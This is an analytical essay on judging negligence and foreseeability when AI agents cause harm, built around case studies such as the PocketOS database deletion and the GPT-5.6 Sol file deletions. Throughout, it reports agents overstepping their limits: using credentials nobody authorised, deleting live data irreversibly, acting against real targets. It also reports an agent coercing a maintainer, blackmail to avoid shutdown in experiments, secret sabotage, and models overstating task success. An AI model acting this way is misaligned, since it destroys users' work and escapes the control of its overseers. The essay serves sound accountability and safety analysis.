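An investigator can tell an instruction from an enforced limit by asking what would happen if the model had already decided to take the forbidden step. The step would succeed if the only safeguard were a sentence in the model's instructions, but it would fail if the model's access key didn't work on the live system. A request for approval that the harness always displays falls between the two, because the model can't skip it but a busy person may approve it without reading it.

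In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. AISI intended the agents to attack only simulated networks, but gave them open internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI stopped the exercise within about an hour of noticing, and has found no resulting harm.

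OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol model took two of those actions, reports that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for the open internet, where the agents could reach strangers. The boundary consisted mostly of these written instructions. AISI did enforce a limit by running the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its own systems. None of the agents tried to break out, so the incident doesn't show how strong that barrier was.

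A clearer instruction might have helped. AISI lists the lack of one among the contributing factors, and explains that with earlier models it was not clear that anyone needed to forbid such behaviour, because their training was supposed to prevent it. But an instruction would have left the connection open, so the result would still have depended on whether the model complied.

AISI left internet access open because a test without it might understate what an attacker could do with the model. It admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough, and that it uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

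Sometimes an agent's instructions describe a limit that does not exist. OpenAI reports that in a separate test, run by the security company Irregular, its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

### Good practice on the day

The oldest benchmark for an agent's permissions is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should have only the access that the job requires. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access in 2026 can't claim that the field was too new for anyone to have advised against it.

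Guidance written for agents is more specific, but the investigator has to check its date. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agents on 9 December 2025. One entry is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. Another is identity and privilege abuse, for which OWASP's example is leaked credentials that let agents "operate far beyond their intended scope". Auth0, a company that sells login software, explains that the list goes with an idea called least agency. This means limiting how freely an agent may use its access without checking with a person, whereas least privilege limits what the agent can access.

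In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and outside systems, and requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions". IMDA gives deleting a database as an example. The controls also include least-privilege access to data, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. However, IMDA also describes a more autonomous arrangement in which people only review the agent's actions afterwards, and concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

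Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with new best practices and case studies. Anyone judging a deletion that happened in April has to use the January version. It would be easy to use the May version by mistake, because most people will find that one.

These documents are voluntary guidance, so departing from them is not automatically negligent, but they are evidence of what careful people recommended. They also address different readers. IMDA wrote for organisations that deploy agents, so its framework is a fair benchmark for the ticket company but a weaker one for the hosting company. A better benchmark for a hosting company is what it already does elsewhere in its product.

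### The PocketOS deletion

In the best-known case, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on Friday 24 April 2026. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and he called 23 April the day before the incident. Live Science also gives 24 April. By then OWASP's list had been public for four and a half months and IMDA's framework for three.

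Crane gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. When the agent encountered the credential mismatch, it decided to delete a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This volume held the live database. The agent found a token and used it to send the delete command through Railway's API. PocketOS had created the token only for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes.

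| Step | Could PocketOS undo it? | What stood in the way, apart from the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file with the token | Yes, by revoking the token | Nothing that Crane mentions |
| The agent sends the delete command | No | Perhaps a setting in Cursor that requires approval; Crane does not say whether it was on |
| Railway deletes the volume | No | A check that the token was valid, which it was |
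| The backups kept with the volume disappear | No | Nothing |

The detail missing from the second row could shift much of the blame. If Cursor asks before running such commands and someone at PocketOS had turned that off, PocketOS removed a limit that Cursor had provided. If Cursor ran the command without asking under its normal settings, much more of the blame would fall on Cursor.

Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and most of the route but disagrees with Crane about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited, so every one was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process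 for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

A narrower token might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to the live site, PocketOS would have needed a token for the live environment, which also contained the live volume. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, but mentions permissions for particular kinds of action only for a separate login system for outside apps. So Crane was apparently wrong that tokens had no limits, but may well have been right that PocketOS could not create one that could only manage domains. An investigator could settle this by testing each type of token on a dummy volume, if Railway confirms that the rules have not changed since April.

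The accounts also differ on the backups because Crane wrote before the data was recovered. At that point the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, and Crane had spent Saturday rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect rental cars. Railway turned out to have separate off-site copies for disasters, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS therefore suffered several days of disruption rather than a permanent loss, which matters for compensation. But PocketOS can take little credit for the recovery, because it apparently didn't know the copies existed, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

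Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. The case against Cursor therefore rests mostly on Crane, who had already contacted lawyers and had reason to make it sound strong. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destroying live systems. In a later confession, which is weak evidence of why it acted, the agent quoted against itself a rule that forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. The rule was only an instruction, and read literally it did not cover the agent's command, which had nothing to do with Git, a program for managing versions of code.

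For each party, an investigator should look for one change that would have prevented the loss whatever the agent had decided to do.

| Party | Change that would have been enough | What the party could have known by 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A recent backup at another company, under a key the agent could not reach | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
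| Railway | A delay before any deletion becomes final, covering the backups too | Its API deleted volumes at once, while its dashboard waited 48 hours |
| Cursor | An enforced block on contact with outside services that the user has not approved | By Crane's account, users had reported agents that ignored orders to stop |
| Anthropic | None | Whatever its own tests had shown about the model |

Anthropic's row is different because Anthropic supplied the model. A better model could have made the agent much less likely to choose the deletion, but it could not have blocked the deletion once the agent had chosen it. The changes in the other rows have gaps as well. PocketOS would still have been offline while it restored its backup, and Cursor's block would have failed if PocketOS had approved Railway for some other job.

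Railway's position is the hardest to defend because it knew that people delete things by mistake and had built a safeguard, but left it out of the interface that programs use. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard, the web page where they manage their storage, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum about improvements and was told that the dashboard had worked this way "for some time". In another post, Abdelwahab shows some of the code, which can delete a volume either immediately or after a delay.

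Another Railway customer had deleted live data with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using it to remove one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The forum gives only an approximate date for the reply, so it may have come after 24 April, but the employee was quoting documentation. Railway's chief executive seems not to have known this. Crane quotes his first reaction to the PocketOS deletion as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible".

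In Railway's defence, Abdelwahab writes that customers' automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. Some customers also want data deleted immediately, for privacy or to stop paying for it. These are reasons to offer immediate deletion, but they hardly justify making it the only option. Railway had also built a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but it made no difference here because the agent used the old API, which was still available.

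Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. The repair is not needed as evidence here, because the dashboard already had the delay before the incident, and extending it to the API probably cost little compared with the losses it could prevent.

PocketOS has a better excuse for the token than for the backups. Even Railway accepts that it was not obvious how much the token could do, and a small firm could reasonably assume that a token made for domains would only manage domains. But the warning about backups was in the documentation, and keeping a copy elsewhere is ordinary advice. PocketOS could reply that Railway sold the feature under the name "backups", and that most customers would take the word at face value.

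### What Amazon's "any tool" argument proves

PocketOS and Railway agree that an AI agent was central to the incident, but Amazon has argued that an agent's part in one of its own outages was a coincidence. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one region in mainland China. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), a Verge article based on Financial Times reporting, says the outage lasted 13 hours and began when Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

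Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and says the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

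If Amazon is right about the role, the permissions alone were enough to allow the outage, and the flaw was there before Kiro used it. Amazon could not then also say that the outage was unforeseeable, because engineers have known for decades that a misconfigured role can let someone delete a live system. A senior employee quoted in OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee counted at least two, but Amazon says the second never happened.

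But the claim that "any tool could have done this" does not show that any tool would have. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote the command into it, whereas Kiro reportedly chose deletion to solve a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers with this role would delete a live environment by mistake in 1 job out of 100,000, and the agent in 1 out of 1,000. The agent would then be 100 times as likely to misuse the same permissions, so a role that was tolerable for engineers may be reckless to give the agent.

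"User error" also leaves open which user made the error, and when. According to The Verge, Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and those were wider than expected. The error could lie with whoever set up the role, with the engineer who let the agent work alone, or with whoever decided that an agent should inherit a person's permissions. Auth0 recommends giving an agent its own identity instead of letting it borrow a user's, though Auth0 sells software that does this. Amazon says it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier requirement for two approvals did not cover the route Kiro took. OWASP's list was at most three weeks old at the time of the outage, so least privilege is a better benchmark for judging Amazon.

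A customer who lost data at Railway on 13 April said that a person had chosen the wrong volume, so people as well as AI agents have caused this kind of loss there. A hosting company that says "anyone could have done this" is admitting that its service had no protection against a common mistake.

### Doing the analysis the same way each time

Two investigators who draw their own diagrams may leave out different things. Engineers who study accidents have more systematic methods, and two of the best known come from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards before an accident and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to examine an accident afterwards. In both, the analyst treats safety as a matter of control and diagrams who or what can give orders to each part of the system and what information comes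 back.

In STPA, the analyst considers four ways each order could cause harm: somebody fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or out of sequence, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For Railway's delete command, the obvious danger is deleting a volume that holds live data. Checking all four also turns up cases that an investigator who knows about PocketOS might miss, such as an agent that deletes the old copy of a database before it has finished making the new one.

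A CAST analyst also establishes what each person or program in control of something was responsible for and what assumptions about the system it acted on. At PocketOS, Crane believed that the token managed domains. The agent, if its later account is right, treated the volume as part of staging only. Railway's chief executive believed that such a deletion was impossible. All three assumptions were wrong, and better information from Railway might have corrected each one. Leveson designed CAST to explain accidents without assigning blame, so a lawyer can't simply copy its conclusions. It is still useful in a negligence dispute because the investigator records what each party believed before judging whether the belief was reasonable.

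### What a map of permissions cannot show

A short route from the agent's permissions to the harm shows that the harm was possible, but not how likely it was. Suppose an agent has to make three bad choices in a row. If it makes each one half the time, 1 run in 8 ends in disaster. If it makes each one 1 time in 20, 1 run in 8,000 does. A drawing of the route would look the same in both cases. Many of Railway's other customers presumably had powerful tokens on their computers in April 2026, and most of them did not lose their databases.

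Broad access may also be right for the job. An agent that repairs live systems has to be able to change them, and AISI could not have measured some abilities without an internet connection. In such cases, much broader permissions than an ordinary user has are weak evidence of negligence. The investigator should look at the company's safeguards, such as a way to reverse changes or a person watching who could stop the agent. AISI can be criticized mainly for having no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

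Knowing the outcome also distorts the drawing. Someone who already knows which key the agent used will go straight to it and think it was obvious. One remedy is to give the inventory to an engineer who hasn't heard what happened and ask for the five most dangerous routes. If the real one is among them, the company could probably have found it. The number of keys matters too, because overlooking the only key to the live system is worse than overlooking one of 400 that the company was in the middle of replacing.

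Some of the ways an agent can cause harm depend on a software flaw that nobody had discovered. If a supposedly sealed test environment has such a flaw, a careful engineer who mapped the agent's permissions the day before would have marked the environment as sealed. Investigators should therefore make two maps of what the agent could reach, one from the information available before the incident and one from what they know now. A step that appears only on the later map may well have been unforeseeable. The steps after it may not have been, because engineers can always suppose that a barrier fails and check what the agent could then reach. If the agent got through an unknown flaw and then found an unprotected credential with broad access, the company may have a good excuse for missing the flaw, but not for leaving the credential unprotected.

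## What was known before the incident

To map an agent's reach as it looked the day before an incident, an investigator has to find out what each party had been told by then. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which a party had, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party because reasonable inquiry would have provided it. The software firm in the ticket case may never have heard of an agent that looks for keys, but it could still lose if an afternoon's reading would have turned up several.

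### The file of prior knowledge

The investigator should put every warning into one dated list. Some come from inside the company, in test results, monitoring alerts, bug reports and messages from worried staff. Others come from the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and known risks at release), from published research and from earlier incidents. For the ticket case, an invented file might look like this:

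| Date | Item | Who had it | How specific it was | Decision it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | News article calling agents unpredictable | Everyone | Not at all | None |
| 11 May | System card: the model sometimes used credentials that nobody had authorised | The software firm's engineers, who chose the model | Names the behaviour but not the damage | Whether to force a stop after a failed login |
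| 20 June | Another customer's complaint that the agent had opened a password file | One support worker at the software firm | Very | The same |
| 3 August | Message: "the old report script still has a live key in it" | Two programmers at the ticket company | Names the key but not the agent | Whether to revoke the key |
| 12 September | Paper on agents that search for keys | Anyone who looked | Very | Probably none, with two days left |
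| 14 September | The agent deletes the live data | | | |

A warning is specific enough if it would have led a careful reader to take a particular precaution. The March article was too general, because the only way to act on it would have been to stop using agents. The May system card was specific enough, even though it doesn't mention tickets or scripts.

The June complaint contradicts the firm's statement that its agent had never searched for a key, but whoever wrote it may not have seen the complaint. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn, if the information matters to their jobs. Even where that rule doesn't apply, the firm has to explain why the support desk never passed on a complaint about passwords.

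Someone also needs the time, authority and an affordable way to act on a warning. The September paper describes the accident almost exactly, but no reasonable company would redesign its product within two days of a paper coming out. The two programmers had six weeks and could have revoked the key in minutes. The investigator should also record how people responded to each warning, because a company that considered a risk and gave reasons for accepting it is in a better position than one that never replied.

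Dates need checking, because companies revise their documents. OpenAI published the system card for its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026 and added a passage about a new testing method to the web version on 3 August. That addition is labelled, and it concerns a different risk from the deletions discussed below. Other companies may not label their additions, so archived copies from before the incident matter. The cut-off applies to when a party could have known something, not when the investigator found it, so an email from May that surfaces in a lawsuit two years later still belongs in the file.

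### When a developer has published nothing

Public documents on commercial agents often lack the developer's safety test results. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documents on 30 prominent agents, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. According to the index's website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents.

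In the Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. They ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that 23 agents "had no third-party testing". This overstates the Index's finding, because some of the companies may have tested thoroughly and published nothing.

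An investigator should treat "none found" as a reason to demand the company's records. If the company tested its agent and saw the behaviour, it had actual knowledge. If it tested and saw nothing, the value of that result depends on the number of relevant runs. If it never tested, it has to argue that a reasonable company wouldn't have tested either.

Published warnings also put developers that report their models' failures at an unfair disadvantage to silent competitors, because the reports give opponents dated proof of what the developer knew. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues could fill in all eight safety entries, so a lawyer who relied on public documents would find more to use against Anthropic than against companies that may have done less about safety. Demanding the same internal records from every developer removes much of the advantage of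 staying silent.

### What OpenAI had reported about GPT-5.6

OpenAI, one of the developers that did publish, reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol, the largest model in the family, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though "absolute rates remain low". OpenAI found this by simulating Sol's deployment and by monitoring staff who were already using it. It attributes the behaviour to Sol's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. OpenAI also suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and found that instructions to persist could make the problem worse.

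On OpenAI's severity scale from 0 to 4, most cases were minor, such as overstating how well a task had gone. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw none at level 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Given that definition, OpenAI can hardly argue that its users should have expected such behaviour without a warning.

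In one example in the system card, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another example, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine, neither of which the user had authorised. Since 9 July, a firm that builds an agent on Sol can't plausibly say that nobody had heard of an agent searching for credentials.

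A "low" rate is hard to judge without a denominator. At the level 3 rate of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, which was about 1 task in 1,600, a programmer who gives an agent ten tasks every working day would encounter one such action about every eight months. Most of these actions would not be deletions, but a rate that sounds negligible per task may still justify a precaution for someone who uses the agent all day.

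OpenAI separately tested whether models avoid destroying data. Testers planted user changes and data in the agent's workspace and checked whether the model finished its task without overwriting them.

| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-sized) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

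OpenAI describes Sol as "strong at avoiding data overwrites", and its combined score equals GPT-5.5's. But the first column implies that failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. The section on this test does not give the number of tasks. A five-point difference could easily be chance with 100 tasks per model, but not with 10,000. The testers also deliberately put data in the way, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

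OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting data, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without those instructions. This may be a sensible improvement, since training can still work when an instruction gets lost. But someone decided to remove a safeguard against data loss, and an investigator should ask for the tests behind that decision.

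### The deletions of July 2026

On Friday 10 July, one day after the system card came out, the investor Matt Shumer posted the first widely read complaint, saying that Sol had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes this and two other reports. The developer Joey Kudish said Sol finished its task correctly, then started a clean-up nobody had asked for. He said a second agent received a wrong or incomplete path during the clean-up and began deleting his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, reported losing data from a live database.

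By 16 July OpenAI had an explanation for most of the file deletions, which Willison (2026) quotes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Sol would try to change HOME, the setting that stores the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when people ran Codex in full-access mode, without a sandbox (an enforced limit on where the agent can write) and without "auto review", an automated check that rejects high-risk actions.

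Sottiaux called it an "honest mistake". That answers a suspicion of malice, but negligence needs no malice, and the model's good faith is no evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care. As in the ticket case, the harm can be described at several levels:

| Description of the harm | Warning before 10 July | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes things nobody asked it to delete | OpenAI's own monitoring, and its system card | A sandbox, or approval of deletions |
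| An agent with full access wipes files outside the project | Users' reports in March, on OpenAI's own forum | A check on the target of any mass deletion |
| The agent redirects HOME and deletes the original folder | No known report | An instruction not to reuse that setting |

OpenAI's best argument is in the last row, since nothing public suggests its staff knew about the mistake with HOME. The middle row matters more, because one check on the deletion target would have stopped several mistakes. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user in Australia reported that on 7 March Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, had deleted files from the Desktop and several project folders. Another user in the thread, who had lost 700 GB, suggested that OpenAI add safeguards on deletion from specific directories.

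Users of competing products had already run into similar trouble. In December 2025, Willison (2025) posted the command Claude Code had used to delete most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders to delete, followed by the symbol for the home directory. The error was different from Sol's, but the same check would have caught it.

So OpenAI had actual knowledge that Sol sometimes deleted things without permission, and at least constructive knowledge that Codex could wipe a user's files in full-access mode. Finding out whether anyone responsible for Codex had read the March thread would require OpenAI's internal records.

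Knowing about a risk does not by itself make a company negligent, and OpenAI had taken a serious precaution. In documentation from before the incident, OpenAI explains that Codex by default can write only to the active workspace and asks for approval before editing files elsewhere. Those settings would normally have made the mistake with HOME harmless, but choosing full access switches them off, and Shumer acknowledged using full access.

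This defence has two weaknesses. One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had turned on full access because Codex could not create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. People predictably switch off limits that obstruct ordinary work, so developers should plan for what happens when they do. Some users may also not have chosen full access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI's August fix closed a route by which full access could start unintentionally. An investigator would have to establish how full access was turned on in each case.

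Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes OpenAI's Sottiaux as writing that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even with full access, and that it happened "extremely rarely". That may be true, but a check on deletions would also cost little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 full-access session in 100,000 destroys files worth $5,000, and that users start 10 million such sessions a year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. A check that interrupts only the deletion of an entire home directory would probably cost much less, and would hardly ever delay legitimate work.

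The users bear some responsibility, but less than the phrase "full access" suggests. Kudish recovered because there were backups, which protect against disk failure as well as an agent's mistakes. The user who lost 700 GB in March accepted part of the blame. A court could reasonably expect more of a professional programmer than of a student who wanted the agent to stop asking questions.

The Lemos case needs separate analysis. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, Lemos had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the users table. The project's test address pointed to the live database, so a person running the same clean-up would presumably have emptied it too. A check on the home directory would not have helped. Counting the three complaints as three cases of one fault would overstate how often the HOME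 mistake occurred and overlook a problem in Lemos's own settings.

Sottiaux's explanation also changed what other developers could be expected to know. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that Anthropic's agent had destroyed a week of Sebastien Guillemot's work while testing a script that cleaned up temporary folders. It attributed the loss to a collision between variables, which sounds close to the mistake with HOME. Sottiaux's explanation had been public for about six weeks by then, so a record of what was known before Anthropic's incident would include it, although OpenAI's record for 10 July would not.

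### Does a published warning help or hurt the company?

A published warning can be evidence about both knowledge and care, which are separate questions. The system card is nearly conclusive on knowledge, because OpenAI could not have written about the virtual machines on 9 July without knowing about them. Its internal alerts presumably date from weeks earlier.

The warning is better evidence of care toward users who could be expected to read it. It appeared around page 18 of a document of about 80 pages, one day before Shumer's loss. A company that puts an agent in charge of live systems should read such a document, and by September the ticket company would have had no excuse for ignoring one. Someone who updates an app at home won't read it, and the law shouldn't treat them as if they had. A short notice beside the full-access switch would have reached far more of the people at risk, so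 an investigator should find out what users saw there.

Advice to users also has to work. OpenAI recommended that users supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. Supervision helps when an agent goes wrong slowly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a user who notices a mass deletion under way may be too late to save much. Advice to keep the sandbox on, or to make a backup first, would have been more useful against this kind of harm. Under the American product rules, a warning does not make up for leaving out an inexpensive safeguard.

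OpenAI measured a risk, reported that it had increased, and released the model with a sandbox on by default. That looks like a company weighing a known risk, which negligence law permits, so the system card should not be read as an admission of negligence. OpenAI's position is weaker on full access. It knew that the model deleted things without permission, had been told that full access could turn this into the loss of a whole disk, and apparently had no final check for people using that mode.

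### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Judging what a party should have known is harder when the only specific warnings come from a laboratory. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent then published an article attacking him personally. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that gives agents broad permissions for personal use.

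Eight months earlier, Anthropic had published experiments in which agents coerced people. In the best-known one, a model managed a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80% or more. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

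The experiments share one important feature with the matplotlib case: an agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way. They differ in most other respects. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to reach its goal, whereas Rathbun could have offered its work to another project. The model also faced replacement, while Rathbun faced only the rejection of a piece of code. A rate of 96% in such a scenario shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is almost no evidence of how often it will happen elsewhere.

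Lynch and colleagues give the same caution about their newer experiments. They searched for scenarios in which models misbehave, adjusted them against particular models, and then ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate in that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and the rate in ordinary work could be far lower. But the finding documents a specific behavior at a known date. If a company's agent secretly altered its research next year, the company could not say that nobody had seen a model do it.

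The 2025 findings made the attack on Shambaugh more foreseeable to some parties than to others. Model developers knew of the findings and could have trained their models against coercion, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. OpenClaw's makers could have required a person's approval before an agent published anything. The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, may never have heard of the research. By the operator's account, which outsiders can't fully check, the agent used models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it was doing. The file describing the agent's character included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

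I think common sense was enough for the operator to see the risk, without laboratory research. Anyone who gives an unsupervised program a blog, a cause and an instruction not to back down should expect that it might publish something unfair about a real person. The operator could have guarded against this by reading each article before it went out, which would have taken a few minutes. The research matters more for the developers and the makers of the harness, because it described a specific behaviour they could have tested for.

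### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

In March, the forum thread was one complaint among a great many, though it is striking to anyone who reads it after the July deletions. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger's complaint about a later OpenAI model, was item 59,060 in Codex's public tracker. The tracker numbers bug reports and proposed code changes in one series, so not all of these items were complaints, but somebody still had to pick out the important complaints.

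In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of its probability. Participants read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred. The group that wasn't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. All the groups read the same passage, and the endings contradicted one another, so the passage can't have justified the increases.

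Fischhoff then asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, or as other people who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. An investigator's promise to ignore the outcome is therefore little protection against this bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They divided 76 people into three groups and gave them parallel evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding near a drawbridge. The precaution was worth taking if the chance of a flood was above 10%. One group decided at a hearing, before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution, and 24% said yes. A second group acted as jurors after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. The third group also acted as jurors, but first received a warning about hindsight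 and advice to consider how else events could have turned out. In that group, 56% found the city negligent.

With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between the first two could be anywhere from under 10 points to nearly 60. The groups also answered slightly different questions, since the jurors' case involved an injured property owner, whom they may have wanted to help. But the direction of the result matches a large body of research. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

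Experienced professionals also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Different reviewers saw the same case with either a temporary or a permanent injury, and the share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An engineer who reviews a deletion may similarly judge the same settings more harshly if the backups failed.

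### Remedies, and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to cut the file off at the date of the incident. This removes later documents, but the reader still knows the outcome, and Fischhoff's results suggest that this knowledge is enough to distort the judgement. It can also distort the file itself. Someone who knows that a key caused the accident will search the company's messages for "key" and find every warning about keys. It is better for someone who doesn't know the outcome to do the search, using terms that also cover other risks, such as "leak", "overcharge" and "outage".

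The next remedy is to count similar warnings that weren't followed by serious harm. Suppose the software firm received 400 complaints in a year as specific as the one about the password file, and serious harm followed two of them. Each complaint then indicated a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm, which is much less damning than the password complaint seems by itself. But if serious harm costs $5 million, each complaint represented an expected loss of $25,000, which clearly justified an hour of an engineer's time but probably not withdrawing the product.

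Such a count is reliable only if its rules are sound. The investigator should decide what makes a complaint "similar" before finding out which ones preceded harm. A complaint that led somebody to fix a fault should not count as a false alarm just because no harm followed.

An investigator can test whether a risk stood out before the accident by asking people who don't know the outcome to rank the risks in the file. The investigator might give 12 engineers the file as it stood the day before the accident, along with a list of 30 things that could go wrong, and ask each of them to pick the five most serious. If they picked at random, about two of them would include the one that happened. If nine do, the risk stood out. If only two do, the firm has decent evidence that it didn't, although a very cheap precaution might still have been worth taking.

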